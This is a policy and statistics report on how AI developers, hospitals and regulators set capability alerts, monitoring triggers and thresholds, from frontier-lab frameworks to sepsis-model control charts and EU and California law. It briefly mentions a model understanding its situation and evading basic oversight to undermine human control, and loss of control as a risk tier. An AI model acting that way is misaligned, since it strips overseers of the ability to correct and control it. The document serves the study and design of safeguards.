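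Added computation and tools at the time of use are the hardest changes to schedule tests around, because outsiders can add both. OpenAI tries to account for them in advance by testing a model at its most capable settings with the best supporting software available, and it treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Neither company says how much extra computation at the time of use would require a new test. It would be easy to write a rule that did, for example by requiring a test at every tenfold increase in the computation users can use on a task.

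Running full tests at every trigger would be expensive, so developers can use a cheap check to decide whether they are worthwhile. After each round of post-training (the later training that shapes how a model behaves), Google DeepMind looks at the new version's size, origin and general test scores. If these suggest a meaningful gain, it may run short versions of its danger tests, and then the full assessment if the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* offers smaller developers a similar sequence that starts with low-cost tests. The first check has to be sensitive because a model that passes it may not be examined further.

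### Early-warning levels at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, published on 17 April 2026, is based mainly on critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Each level has a lower alert threshold, which should flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The company can use test scores, expert judgement and other information to decide whether a model has reached the alert threshold. If progress speeds up, it may test more often or adjust the threshold.

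This definition allows for growth between assessments (g × t₁ in the formula), but not explicitly for growth while engineers build safeguards. The company says it will apply some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, where appropriate, but may decide on the specific measures only once a model reaches that level, since it can't always predict what will be suitable. If a necessary safeguard takes three months to build, a warning that covers only the gap between assessments could come three months too late.

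When an alert fires, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the model is far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is sometimes right, because the threshold may have been badly set. But NASA also loosened its limits on O-ring damage after they were exceeded, so the case for changing a threshold should not rest on the score that set off the alert.

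Version 3.1 also added tracked capability levels, which cover significant but less than severe risks. One concerns biological and similar weapons. Another applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out it significantly undermining human control. A model at a tracked level needs a review of its remaining risk, but not the fuller safety case required at a critical level. Tracked levels therefore also give earlier warning of severe risks, although the framework has no tracked level for cyberattacks. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the tracked levels as an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

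OpenAI uses a different arrangement in version 2 of its framework, from April 2025. Before deploying any model the framework covers, OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen beforehand as signs that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The framework doesn't include the scores, so outsiders can't calculate how much warning they give. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study. If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards without waiting for a formal finding, which shortens t₂.

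OpenAI's two main capability thresholds, High and Critical, also give it warning. For AI that improves itself, OpenAI says it must have made significant progress on the safeguards for Critical by the time a model reaches High. Nobody can confirm the fivefold speed-up that would count as Critical until it has lasted several months, so OpenAI pairs it with a leading indicator, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. Google DeepMind's threshold for accelerated research has the same problem, because a model reaches it only after its use has substantially sped up progress.

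OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with California and EU law, says the company has sometimes treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. This provides a safety margin when the evidence is unclear, but it doesn't give early warning by itself, because the model may already be at the limit when the doubt arises.

### Matching the response to the warning

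A developer with only one alert must choose between an early warning that often proves unnecessary and a late one that leaves little time to respond. Using several alerts, each with its own response, avoids much of this problem. The hypothetical scheme below uses the Cybench figures and assumes growth of 3 points a month. After the first alert, the developer tests monthly instead of every two months, which raises the level for preparing safeguards from 40 to 43.

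| Measured score | Response | A similar step in a company's framework or practice |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Test every month | Google DeepMind may test more often if progress speeds up |
| 40 | Run a full assessment, which takes a month | OpenAI's panel can order a deep dive |
| 43 | Start preparing safeguards, whatever stage the assessment has reached | OpenAI starts before a formal finding |
| 52 | Restrict who can use the model, and with which tools | OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August 2026 |
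| 55 | Halt development until the safeguards are ready | OpenAI's rule for Critical models, until it has specified adequate safeguards |

Each alert level leaves time for the step that follows. A model scoring just under 40 could reach 43 at the next monthly test, 46 by the end of the assessment, and 55 after three more months of work on safeguards, when its true ability might be 60. The early responses require few resources and are easy to reverse, so a false alarm leads to little more than some extra testing.

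OpenAI used several of these responses at once in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Before it had a firm finding, OpenAI restricted the model's network and tool access, extended monitoring, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet the new security requirements.

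OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical finding on 1 September. By then the company considered its safeguards sufficient for release, and it had restarted a large training run on 28 August after putting new security requirements in place. OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February and delayed parts of Astra's development while it finished, so the work took longer than a t₂ of three or four weeks might suggest. Pausing reduces g, so it can provide time that a late alert did not, but it is disruptive, and the people in charge have to be willing to do it.

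### The cost of warning too early

A low alert level has drawbacks too. Suppose the developer sets the alert at 25 because it expects growth of 6 points a month, but the real rate is 3. The model takes ten months to go from the alert to the limit, so safeguards that take three months to build could sit unused for up to seven months.

Safeguards can use resources and delay work even when they catch nothing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as running the models it watches. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems. The company gave priority to moving safety research, which suggests that the restrictions were delaying some of that work too. Repeated false alarms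 could also lead staff to ignore later ones.

A simple calculation shows how cautious to be. Let c be the cost of having safeguards ready a month too early, and d the expected harm from having them ready a month too late. If both costs grow in proportion to the delay, the total expected cost is lowest when the chance of being late is:

c / (c + d)

If an alert that fires a month too early costs $10 million and one that fires a month too late costs $190 million, the developer should accept a 5% chance of being late. It could then set g at a growth rate it thinks has only a 5% chance of being exceeded. For a harm as large as a pandemic, d would be so much larger than c that the alert should fire very early, even though it would often turn out to be unnecessary.

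The developer bears c, while other people suffer most of d, so a company that counts only its own losses will set its alerts too high. This is a reason for someone outside the company to review the estimates, especially the growth rate g, because a low estimate of g raises the alert level without any visible change to the limit.

### Forecasting the next level

The growth rate is a forecast. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed forecasting alongside tracking and evaluating risks, and the 2025 version can apply to an unfinished model if a forecast indicates severe risk. In its template, METR asks developers to define at least one level of risk beyond their current models and to estimate when they will reach it.

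A forecast is most useful here when it gives the probability that a model will reach the limit by a certain date. A developer might accept a 5% chance of being late and need three months to put its safeguards in place. It should then start work as soon as it sees more than a 5% chance that a model will reach the limit within three months, even if every model so far has scored below the alert level. If it reviews the forecast only every two months, it should look five months ahead.

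The time between alert levels can be short. OpenAI first deployed a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and six months later it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached Critical. In its 2025 framework, the company had expected to revise the document before any of its models reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it still described a broader revision as future work.

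One case is weak evidence of how well companies forecast in general, and companies rarely publish predictions precise enough to check. A developer can at least keep its own record by writing down the score it expects, with a range, before each test. If results are repeatedly near or above the top of that range, the developer has set g too low and has to lower the alert level before the next test.

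## How monitoring triggers work once a system is in use

A system can pass every test before release and become unsafe later without anyone changing it. For example, a hospital using the system may begin to admit older patients, or its laboratory may replace a machine whose readings the system uses. Monitoring triggers are meant to catch such changes. The people who run the system have to agree on the details of these triggers before release, because they will have little time to do so during a failure.

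### What to decide before release

For each signal it records, the hospital group has to decide what range is normal, what value calls for a response, who responds and how fast. It also has to decide when to switch the model off. Its plan for the sepsis model might look like this:

| Signal | Normal range | What sets off a response | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per week | About 22 | A running total of the excess passes 16 | Engineers look for the cause within two working days |
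| Patients without laboratory results | Under 2% | 5% on any day | Engineers check the data feed the same day |
| Share of the last 200 sepsis cases missed | About 10% | More than 12% | A senior doctor opens an investigation within a week |
| The same share | About 10% | More than 15% | The doctor orders extra nursing rounds at once, and switches the model off if nobody has fixed the cause within a month |
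| Deaths from sepsis without a flag | None | One | The doctor reviews the case the same day |
| Time since the last new score | 15 minutes | One hour | Wards go back to screening without the model |

The two conditions for switching off the model differ because switching it off carries different risks in each case. Turning off a model that misses 18% could harm patients in the short run if nurses alone would miss more, so the plan allows a month with extra rounds. A model that has stopped producing scores is worse than no model, because nurses may take the lack of a flag as reassurance. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) recommends having procedures to bypass or deactivate a system, with a backup to take over, and regularly reviewing the incident thresholds for using those procedures.

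*Policy Cards* (2025), which proposes a machine-readable format for the rules an AI agent must follow, includes a plan for an agent that sorts patients by urgency. Its detectors respond to a confidence score below 0.8, any missing vital sign, or an intake longer than 300 seconds, and a clinical board reviews the system every 14 days. If the agent issues a diagnosis or prescription by itself, the operators must carry out a plan to withdraw it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds signals from staff, such as how often clinicians override the system, and combines scheduled reviews with reviews after incidents, sudden changes in performance or software updates.

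Many hospitals have no such plan. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for monitoring after release. In an interview for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything". The hospital then settled for an annual check.

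### The false-alarm arithmetic

Suppose the group first uses the model on its high-risk wards, where 50 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis. The model catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

true flags = 0.90 × 50 = 45

false flags = 0.10 × 950 = 95

share of flags that are genuine = 45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

The group then extends the model to all its wards, where only 20 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis. The model now correctly flags 18 of those 20 and wrongly flags 98 others, so the share of flags that are correct falls to about 16%, although the model has not changed.

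If the group had set a trigger to go off when fewer than 25% of flags were genuine, its engineers would now be looking for a fault that doesn't exist. The same trigger can also miss a real fault. Suppose sepsis becomes more common, with 100 cases per 1,000 patients, and the model deteriorates until it catches only 70% of them. It raises 70 true flags and 90 false ones, so 44% are genuine. That share is higher than before, so the trigger doesn't go off, even though the model is missing 30% of cases, twice the limit.

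A trigger for the model's performance should use the miss rate and the rate of false flags among patients without sepsis, since neither changes just because more or fewer people are ill. The group should record how common sepsis is as a separate signal. The share of flags that are genuine should also have a trigger, because it determines how much of the nurses' work is wasted, but the response to that trigger may be to change staffing rather than the model.

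### What happened with a widely used sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US health-records company, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study of 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

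Patients flagged by Epic's sepsis prediction tool had only a 12% chance of having sepsis, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had reported much better results, partly because it defined sepsis differently. It identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. An alert could therefore count as a correct prediction even if a doctor had already recognised the sepsis.

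Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. At each site they chose the alert score that caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 7% and 14% of the patients flagged by the original model had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the new one, which did better at every site.

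At that setting, the new version still misses 40% of cases, so it would fail the 15% limit in the sepsis project. A lower alert score would catch more cases but also raise more false alarms. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's score. The true miss rate may also be higher, because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, when the model is unreliable. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan.

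The number of false alarms depends heavily on how one counts them, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined an untuned copy of the new version at three Massachusetts hospitals. It found six false alerts for every true one when counting each patient once, and 24 when counting each prediction separately.

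Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one would greatly reduce the number of alerts, without making the remaining ones more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting reduced the model's ability to tell patients apart almost to chance, probably because an early false alert suppressed a later, useful one. A hospital should therefore decide how it will mute alerts, and whether it will count patients or alerts, before it decides how many false alarms are acceptable.

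The miss rate and false-flag rate don't depend on how common sepsis is, but they can change with the kind of patient. In the results by age, the model wrongly flagged 32% of patients over 69 who didn't have sepsis, but under 1% of such patients under 34. As a result, only 14% of the older patients' alerts were genuine, compared with 23% for the younger patients. This was despite sepsis being ten times as common in the older group, at 7%, which would otherwise make a larger share of their alerts genuine.

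### Fixed limits and control charts

The simplest trigger is a fixed limit, such as a 15% miss rate. In small samples, chance alone can push the rate over the limit. The hospital group sees about 17 sepsis cases a month, so three misses are enough to raise the monthly rate to nearly 18%. A model with a true miss rate of 10% will miss three or more cases in about 24% of months, so a monthly limit of 15% would produce about three false alarms a year.

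The plan avoids this by counting misses over the last 200 cases, but that makes it slow to detect changes. If the miss rate suddenly rose from 10% to 30%, the 200-case average would take about three months to pass 15%.

A control chart sets its limits according to how much the signal normally varies. Engineers plot each new value and respond if it lies more than three standard deviations from the usual average. If the model normally raises 22 flags a week with a standard deviation of 4, the limits are 10 and 34. If the counts follow a normal distribution and nothing has changed, the weekly count will fall outside these limits about once every 370 weeks.

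Such a chart quickly catches a large, sudden change, like a laboratory switching units. It is poor at catching a small, lasting change because it checks each week's data without taking earlier weeks into account.

### The cumulative sum chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they amount to something. Its update rule for detecting an increase is:

S<sub>n</sub> = max(0, S<sub>n−1</sub> + x<sub>n</sub> − μ − k)

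Here x<sub>n</sub> is the latest value, μ is the normal average, and S is a running total that starts at zero. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h. Each update subtracts the allowance k, so S tends to fall back towards zero under ordinary variation, and it can never go below zero. A second chart with the signs reversed detects a decrease.

For the weekly flags, let μ be 22, k be 2 and h be 16. From week 3 in the example below, the model raises a few more flags than usual:

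| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 23 | 20 | 27 | 25 | 28 | 24 | 29 | 26 | 27 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 13 | 15 | 18 |

The alarm goes off in week 9. No single week comes near the control chart's limit of 34.

The best k is half the size of the change that the hospital most wants to catch. The limit h then determines how often false alarms occur. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university course notes, gives values of h for different false-alarm rates and a formula that approximates the delay. The table uses both, with k, h and the changes measured in standard deviations:

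| k | h | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect a change of 0.5 | Change of 1 | Change of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 50 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 200 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 1,000 | 39 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 5.6 | 200 | 19 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 200 | 34 | 9 | 3 |
| Control chart with the same false-alarm rate | | 200 | 53 | 17 | 4 |

With k at 0.5, raising h from 2.2 to 5.1 makes false alarms 20 times rarer but only about doubles the time needed to detect a change of one standard deviation. A smaller k helps detect small changes.

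FDA researchers and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulations. *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024) simulated a fall of 0.6 standard deviations in a model's performance. With k at 0.6, raising h from 4 to 5 lengthened the average delay from 27 to 37 days and the time between false alarms from 404 to 1,251 days. With k at 1 and h at 4, the chart took 184 days to detect the fall. The paper also tested the method on real mammograms. A noise filter applied to the images changed how often a cancer-detection model wrongly flagged healthy patients, and at 100 examinations a day, the chart detected the change in about three days.

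All these figures hold only if each value is independent of the last, which is often untrue in a hospital. A flu season, for example, can raise the number of flags for weeks. Bourazas shows that a moderate correlation (0.5) between successive values cuts the average time between false alarms from 200 periods to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each value from the earlier ones and chart the prediction errors.

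False alarms also add up across charts. If the group tracks ten signals on each of four wards, it has 40 charts. If each chart gives a false alarm every 200 weeks, the group's engineers will get one about every five weeks. To get fewer, they can track fewer signals or raise h.

A CUSUM chart also needs a starting period in which the system is working properly, to establish the average and the normal variation. The hospital can get this by recording the model's scores without showing them to staff. Before this period begins, it can commit to an acceptable rate of false alarms. The *AIM-CU* tool calculates the chart's settings from that rate and estimates the resulting delay in detecting a change.

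### Measures of change in the input data

The hospital can also compare the patients the model sees now with those in its test records, which doesn't require knowing who had sepsis. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts patients into groups and compares the groups' shares:

PSI = Σ (q<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>) × ln(q<sub>i</sub> / p<sub>i</sub>)

Here p<sub>i</sub> is a group's share in the reference data and q<sub>i</sub> is its share now. If the shares haven't changed, the index is zero. A common rule of thumb is to treat anything below 0.1 as unimportant.

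Suppose the share of patients under 34 falls from 25% to 15%, the share over 69 rises from 25% to 35%, and the rest stay at 50%. The index is about 0.085, which counts as little change under the rule of thumb. But with the false-alert rates that Tuttle and colleagues found in each age group, the share of patients without sepsis whom the model wrongly flags would rise from about 13% to 16%, a quarter more false flags. Conversely, a large change in an input the model barely uses might have no effect at all.

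Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to test separately for changes in data and loss of performance, each with a stated error rate. Models that read images need other measures. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes methods that compare scanner metadata, compressed representations of the images, or the spread of the model's predictions. The best control chart depends on the type of change. In simulations for *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), three-standard-deviation limits worked well for spotting a single unusual image, while cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts were better for gradual drift.

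An alarm about input data should lead to an investigation before anyone alters the model. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends setting in advance the thresholds for refining a model, and finding the precise cause before acting. For example, if a laboratory has started reporting results in the wrong units, retraining on those results would build the error into the model.

### When true outcomes arrive late or never

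The hospital learns fairly soon which patients had sepsis, but the most recent figures can still be misleading. Staff may identify a flagged case the same day but not find an unflagged one until they review the records weeks later, so last month's miss rate will look too low. The group can avoid this by setting a waiting period, say 30 days, and leaving newer cases out of the calculation.

For some systems, nobody finds out whether an output was right unless someone checks. If an AI system reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, for example, nobody reviews the ones it passes. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of these X-rays, because hospitals report too few problems with medical devices for incident reports alone to be enough.

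Random checks work poorly when errors are rare. If 20 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, the model leaves 884 unflagged, and only two of those have sepsis. A random sample of 100 unflagged patients has about a 20% chance of including at least one of those two. The hospital would find more errors by sampling heavily from patients who scored just below the alert level or later moved to intensive care. It would then have to weight the results to estimate the overall miss rate.

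Another option is to chart the model's output. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) tracked the share of scans that a breast-cancer model called negative. CUSUM detected a change of 1.5 standard deviations within five days on average, with 293 days between false alarms. However, that share stays the same if the model starts missing more cancers and wrongly flags the same number of additional healthy patients.

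Outcomes can also misrepresent a model's accuracy when staff act on its advice. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes how clinicians may treat a flagged patient and prevent the predicted harm, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. Wong and colleagues point out that alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Their definition of sepsis required a laboratory culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new model arrived, which suggests that the effect was small in their study.

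### Monitoring language models

A hospital that uses a language model to summarise records, translate leaflets and answer questions cannot track one miss rate for all of these tasks. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes that hospitals organise monitoring by capability, such as summarising. If summaries of X-ray reports started to leave out findings, staff would check other summaries too.

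Operators often use a second model to score the system's outputs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared several statistical methods and found that a single calibrated threshold on such a score was simple and effective. But the monitor can only be as reliable as the score, and the second model can change too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that hospitals track the versions of these judging models, monitor them for drift and periodically revalidate them.

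False alarms are a much bigger problem at the scale of a public chatbot than on a hospital ward. Suppose people hold 10 million conversations a day, and 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest produces 90 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. If a slower second check keeps 90% of the true flags and removes 99% of the false ones, staff have to read about 180 conversations, nearly half of which are dangerous. The second check also discards nine dangerous conversations that the filter had caught.

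*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes AI providers using layers of this kind, with fast filters during the conversation, more thorough checks on whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. Automatic checks still miss a lot. The paper cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An operator therefore needs a way for users and staff to report problems, and someone with the authority to act on a report even when the monitoring data looks normal.

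Monitoring methods are still immature. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) followed three workshops and a review of 87 papers, and it still lists as open questions who should monitor a system, what they should monitor and how often.

### Incidents and near misses as triggers

Charts are of little use for harms that are both rare and severe. Suppose a hospital will tolerate a certain kind of fatal failure at most once in ten years. Even if the true rate is at that limit, there is about a 10% chance of at least one failure in the first year, so a single death doesn't show that the rate is too high. Two deaths in the first year would be strong evidence, since the chance of that at the same rate is only about 0.5%, but the hospital would have to wait for a second death to get it.

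For these harms, a single event must be enough to trigger a response, such as an investigation or a temporary halt, neither of which requires proof that the limit has been broken. In the triage plan in *Policy Cards*, for example, the agent is withdrawn if it issues a single prescription, whether or not a patient takes the medicine.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Near misses are usually more common than the harm itself, so they give earlier warning. If a hospital's sepsis model misses 20 patients in a year and nurses find 14 of them in time, the hospital can learn from those 14 near misses as well as from the six patients who weren't treated in time. As safeguards improve, a larger share of failures appear only as near misses.

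Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for this. Definitions are part of the problem. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes events that nearly caused harm, but the OECD's definition of an AI incident covers only actual harm, as does the term "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act. If a company based its triggers on either of the narrower definitions, they would activate only after harm had occurred.

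The operator also has to decide whether to count failures or the people exposed to them. Suppose a broken data feed causes the model to miss three patients in one weekend, and nurses find all three. This could count as one failure or three near misses, and a trigger set at three near misses a month would go off only under the second count. Sidhu and colleagues list the treatment of repeated failures as an open problem. For severe harms, it is safer to let either the number of failures or the number of people exposed trigger the response.

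The number of reports is a poor measure of safety by itself, because it may rise when a manager encourages staff to report or fall when nurses grow tired of filling in forms. The content of each report is more useful, provided someone has to act on it. NASA's engineers studied each near miss with the O-rings but kept accepting the damage because the shuttle had landed safely. A near-miss trigger therefore needs a rule that a case can't be closed just because the outcome was good.

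## What laws and standards require to be fixed in advance

Developers can adopt the practices described so far voluntarily, but some governments now require parts of them. The rules differ in what a company must write down, how early, and who may check it. Most let the company choose the limit itself.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act classes two groups of systems as high-risk: AI for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education and policing, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, the provider (usually the developer) must test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to its purpose.

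The Act doesn't define a probabilistic threshold or give any numbers. The hospital group's rule for its sepsis test, at most 21 misses in 200 cases, would fit the description, but so would a rule that allowed 80 misses. An authority that objected to the second rule would have to argue that missing 40% of cases is not appropriate for a sepsis warning system.

Article 9 also does not specify how far in advance "prior" means. A provider could train the model, see how it performs on practice data, and set the threshold the day before the formal test. This would comply with the wording of the rule, but the provider would already know roughly what score to expect.

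The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and in practice the provider is the first to judge it. For most systems in the first group, providers also certify their own compliance, while many regulated products need approval from an outside assessment body. Providers must keep technical documentation that includes dated and signed test reports. If the provider recorded when it set the threshold, an inspector can compare that date with the dates on the reports.

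National authorities can still overrule the provider, under powers set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. They can evaluate a system they have reason to think is dangerous and, if it breaks the rules, order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. Under Article 82 they can also demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but endangers people's health, safety or rights. An authority could therefore act against a sepsis model whose limit is too lenient, but it would first have to notice the problem.

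### The monitoring plan and the new dates

Article 9 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved its start date to 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A sepsis model that counts as a medical device and needs outside assessment would fall under the later one.

If a system is already on the market when the rules start, they apply only once its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission can also relax Article 9 for products covered by other safety laws that protect people equally well, which could include medical devices.

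One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. These are supposed to set out in detail how providers can comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, the EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

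Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release and to follow a written plan. Providers must complete the plan before release, as part of the technical documentation. The Act's earlier wording, in *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to issue detailed rules by February 2026, with a template and a list of what the plan must contain. The amended law requires only guidance with a template, by 2 September 2027. Providers in the first group will then have three months to use it before their deadline.

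It is unclear when the monitoring duty begins. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) points out that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, and the monitoring duty is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists the duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in many regulated products (*Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*). However, the rules that define a high-risk system are in Chapter III and don't apply yet, so a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a company that sells medical AI would be safer with a monitoring plan.

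### The EU code for general-purpose models

Other articles of the Act cover general-purpose models. They require providers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are risks of large-scale harm, but they give little detail. Independent experts therefore led the drafting of a voluntary code that explains how to comply. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires a company that signs it to write a safety framework with these parts:

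| Part of the framework | What the company must write |
|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Measurable levels of capability for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached |
| Acceptance criteria | How it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this is good enough |
| Safeguards | What it would need to put in place at each tier |
| Trigger points | When it will run lighter tests, based for example on time, training compute or who has access |
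| Forecasts | When it expects to have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached |
| Outside influence | Whether governments or others have a say in the decision to proceed |

A company must use tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. It must also judge the total risk, which many companies neglect in their own frameworks. When it applies the criteria, it must leave a safety margin to allow for gains in capability after the test, tests that understate what the model can do, and users getting around safeguards.

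The company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they are not acceptable, or soon won't be, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or recall it.

Before release, the company also writes a report on the model for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In the report, the company must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. These conditions work much like monitoring triggers, because the company has to update the report if one occurs. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months. The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death.

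The code requires the tiers to be measurable, but a company may express its estimate of the risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical". It can therefore comply without stating the probability of disaster it accepts.

It also gives companies some leeway on timing. A company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model of this kind, and at least two weeks before release. By then it may already have tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It may also revise the framework at any time, including after a bad result. Every revision needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why, and the AI Office must receive the full text within five business days. If a company raised a tier just after a model had reached it, the AI Office would have evidence of the change, but the public might see only a summary, or nothing.

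At least once a year after release, the company must check whether its framework is still adequate and record any failures to follow it.

### Who has signed and how enforcement works

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

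Sources disagree about whether signing the code gives a company a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume it complies with the Act. CSET wrote in July 2025 that it would. European Parliament Research says that only official EU standards can provide this, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026. The code's text supports the second view, since it describes adherence as not conclusive evidence of compliance.

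The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission enforces the Act rather than the code, but the AI Office may monitor whether signatories keep to the code. The Commission can demand a company's documents. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if a systemic risk needs investigating, the AI Office can test the model and ask for access to its source code. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a dangerous model.

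Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and how it uses the results to decide on release. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

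The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This sets the size of the harm for a risk threshold, but not the highest acceptable probability or the time period. Companies have to set those themselves, and may describe them in words rather than numbers.

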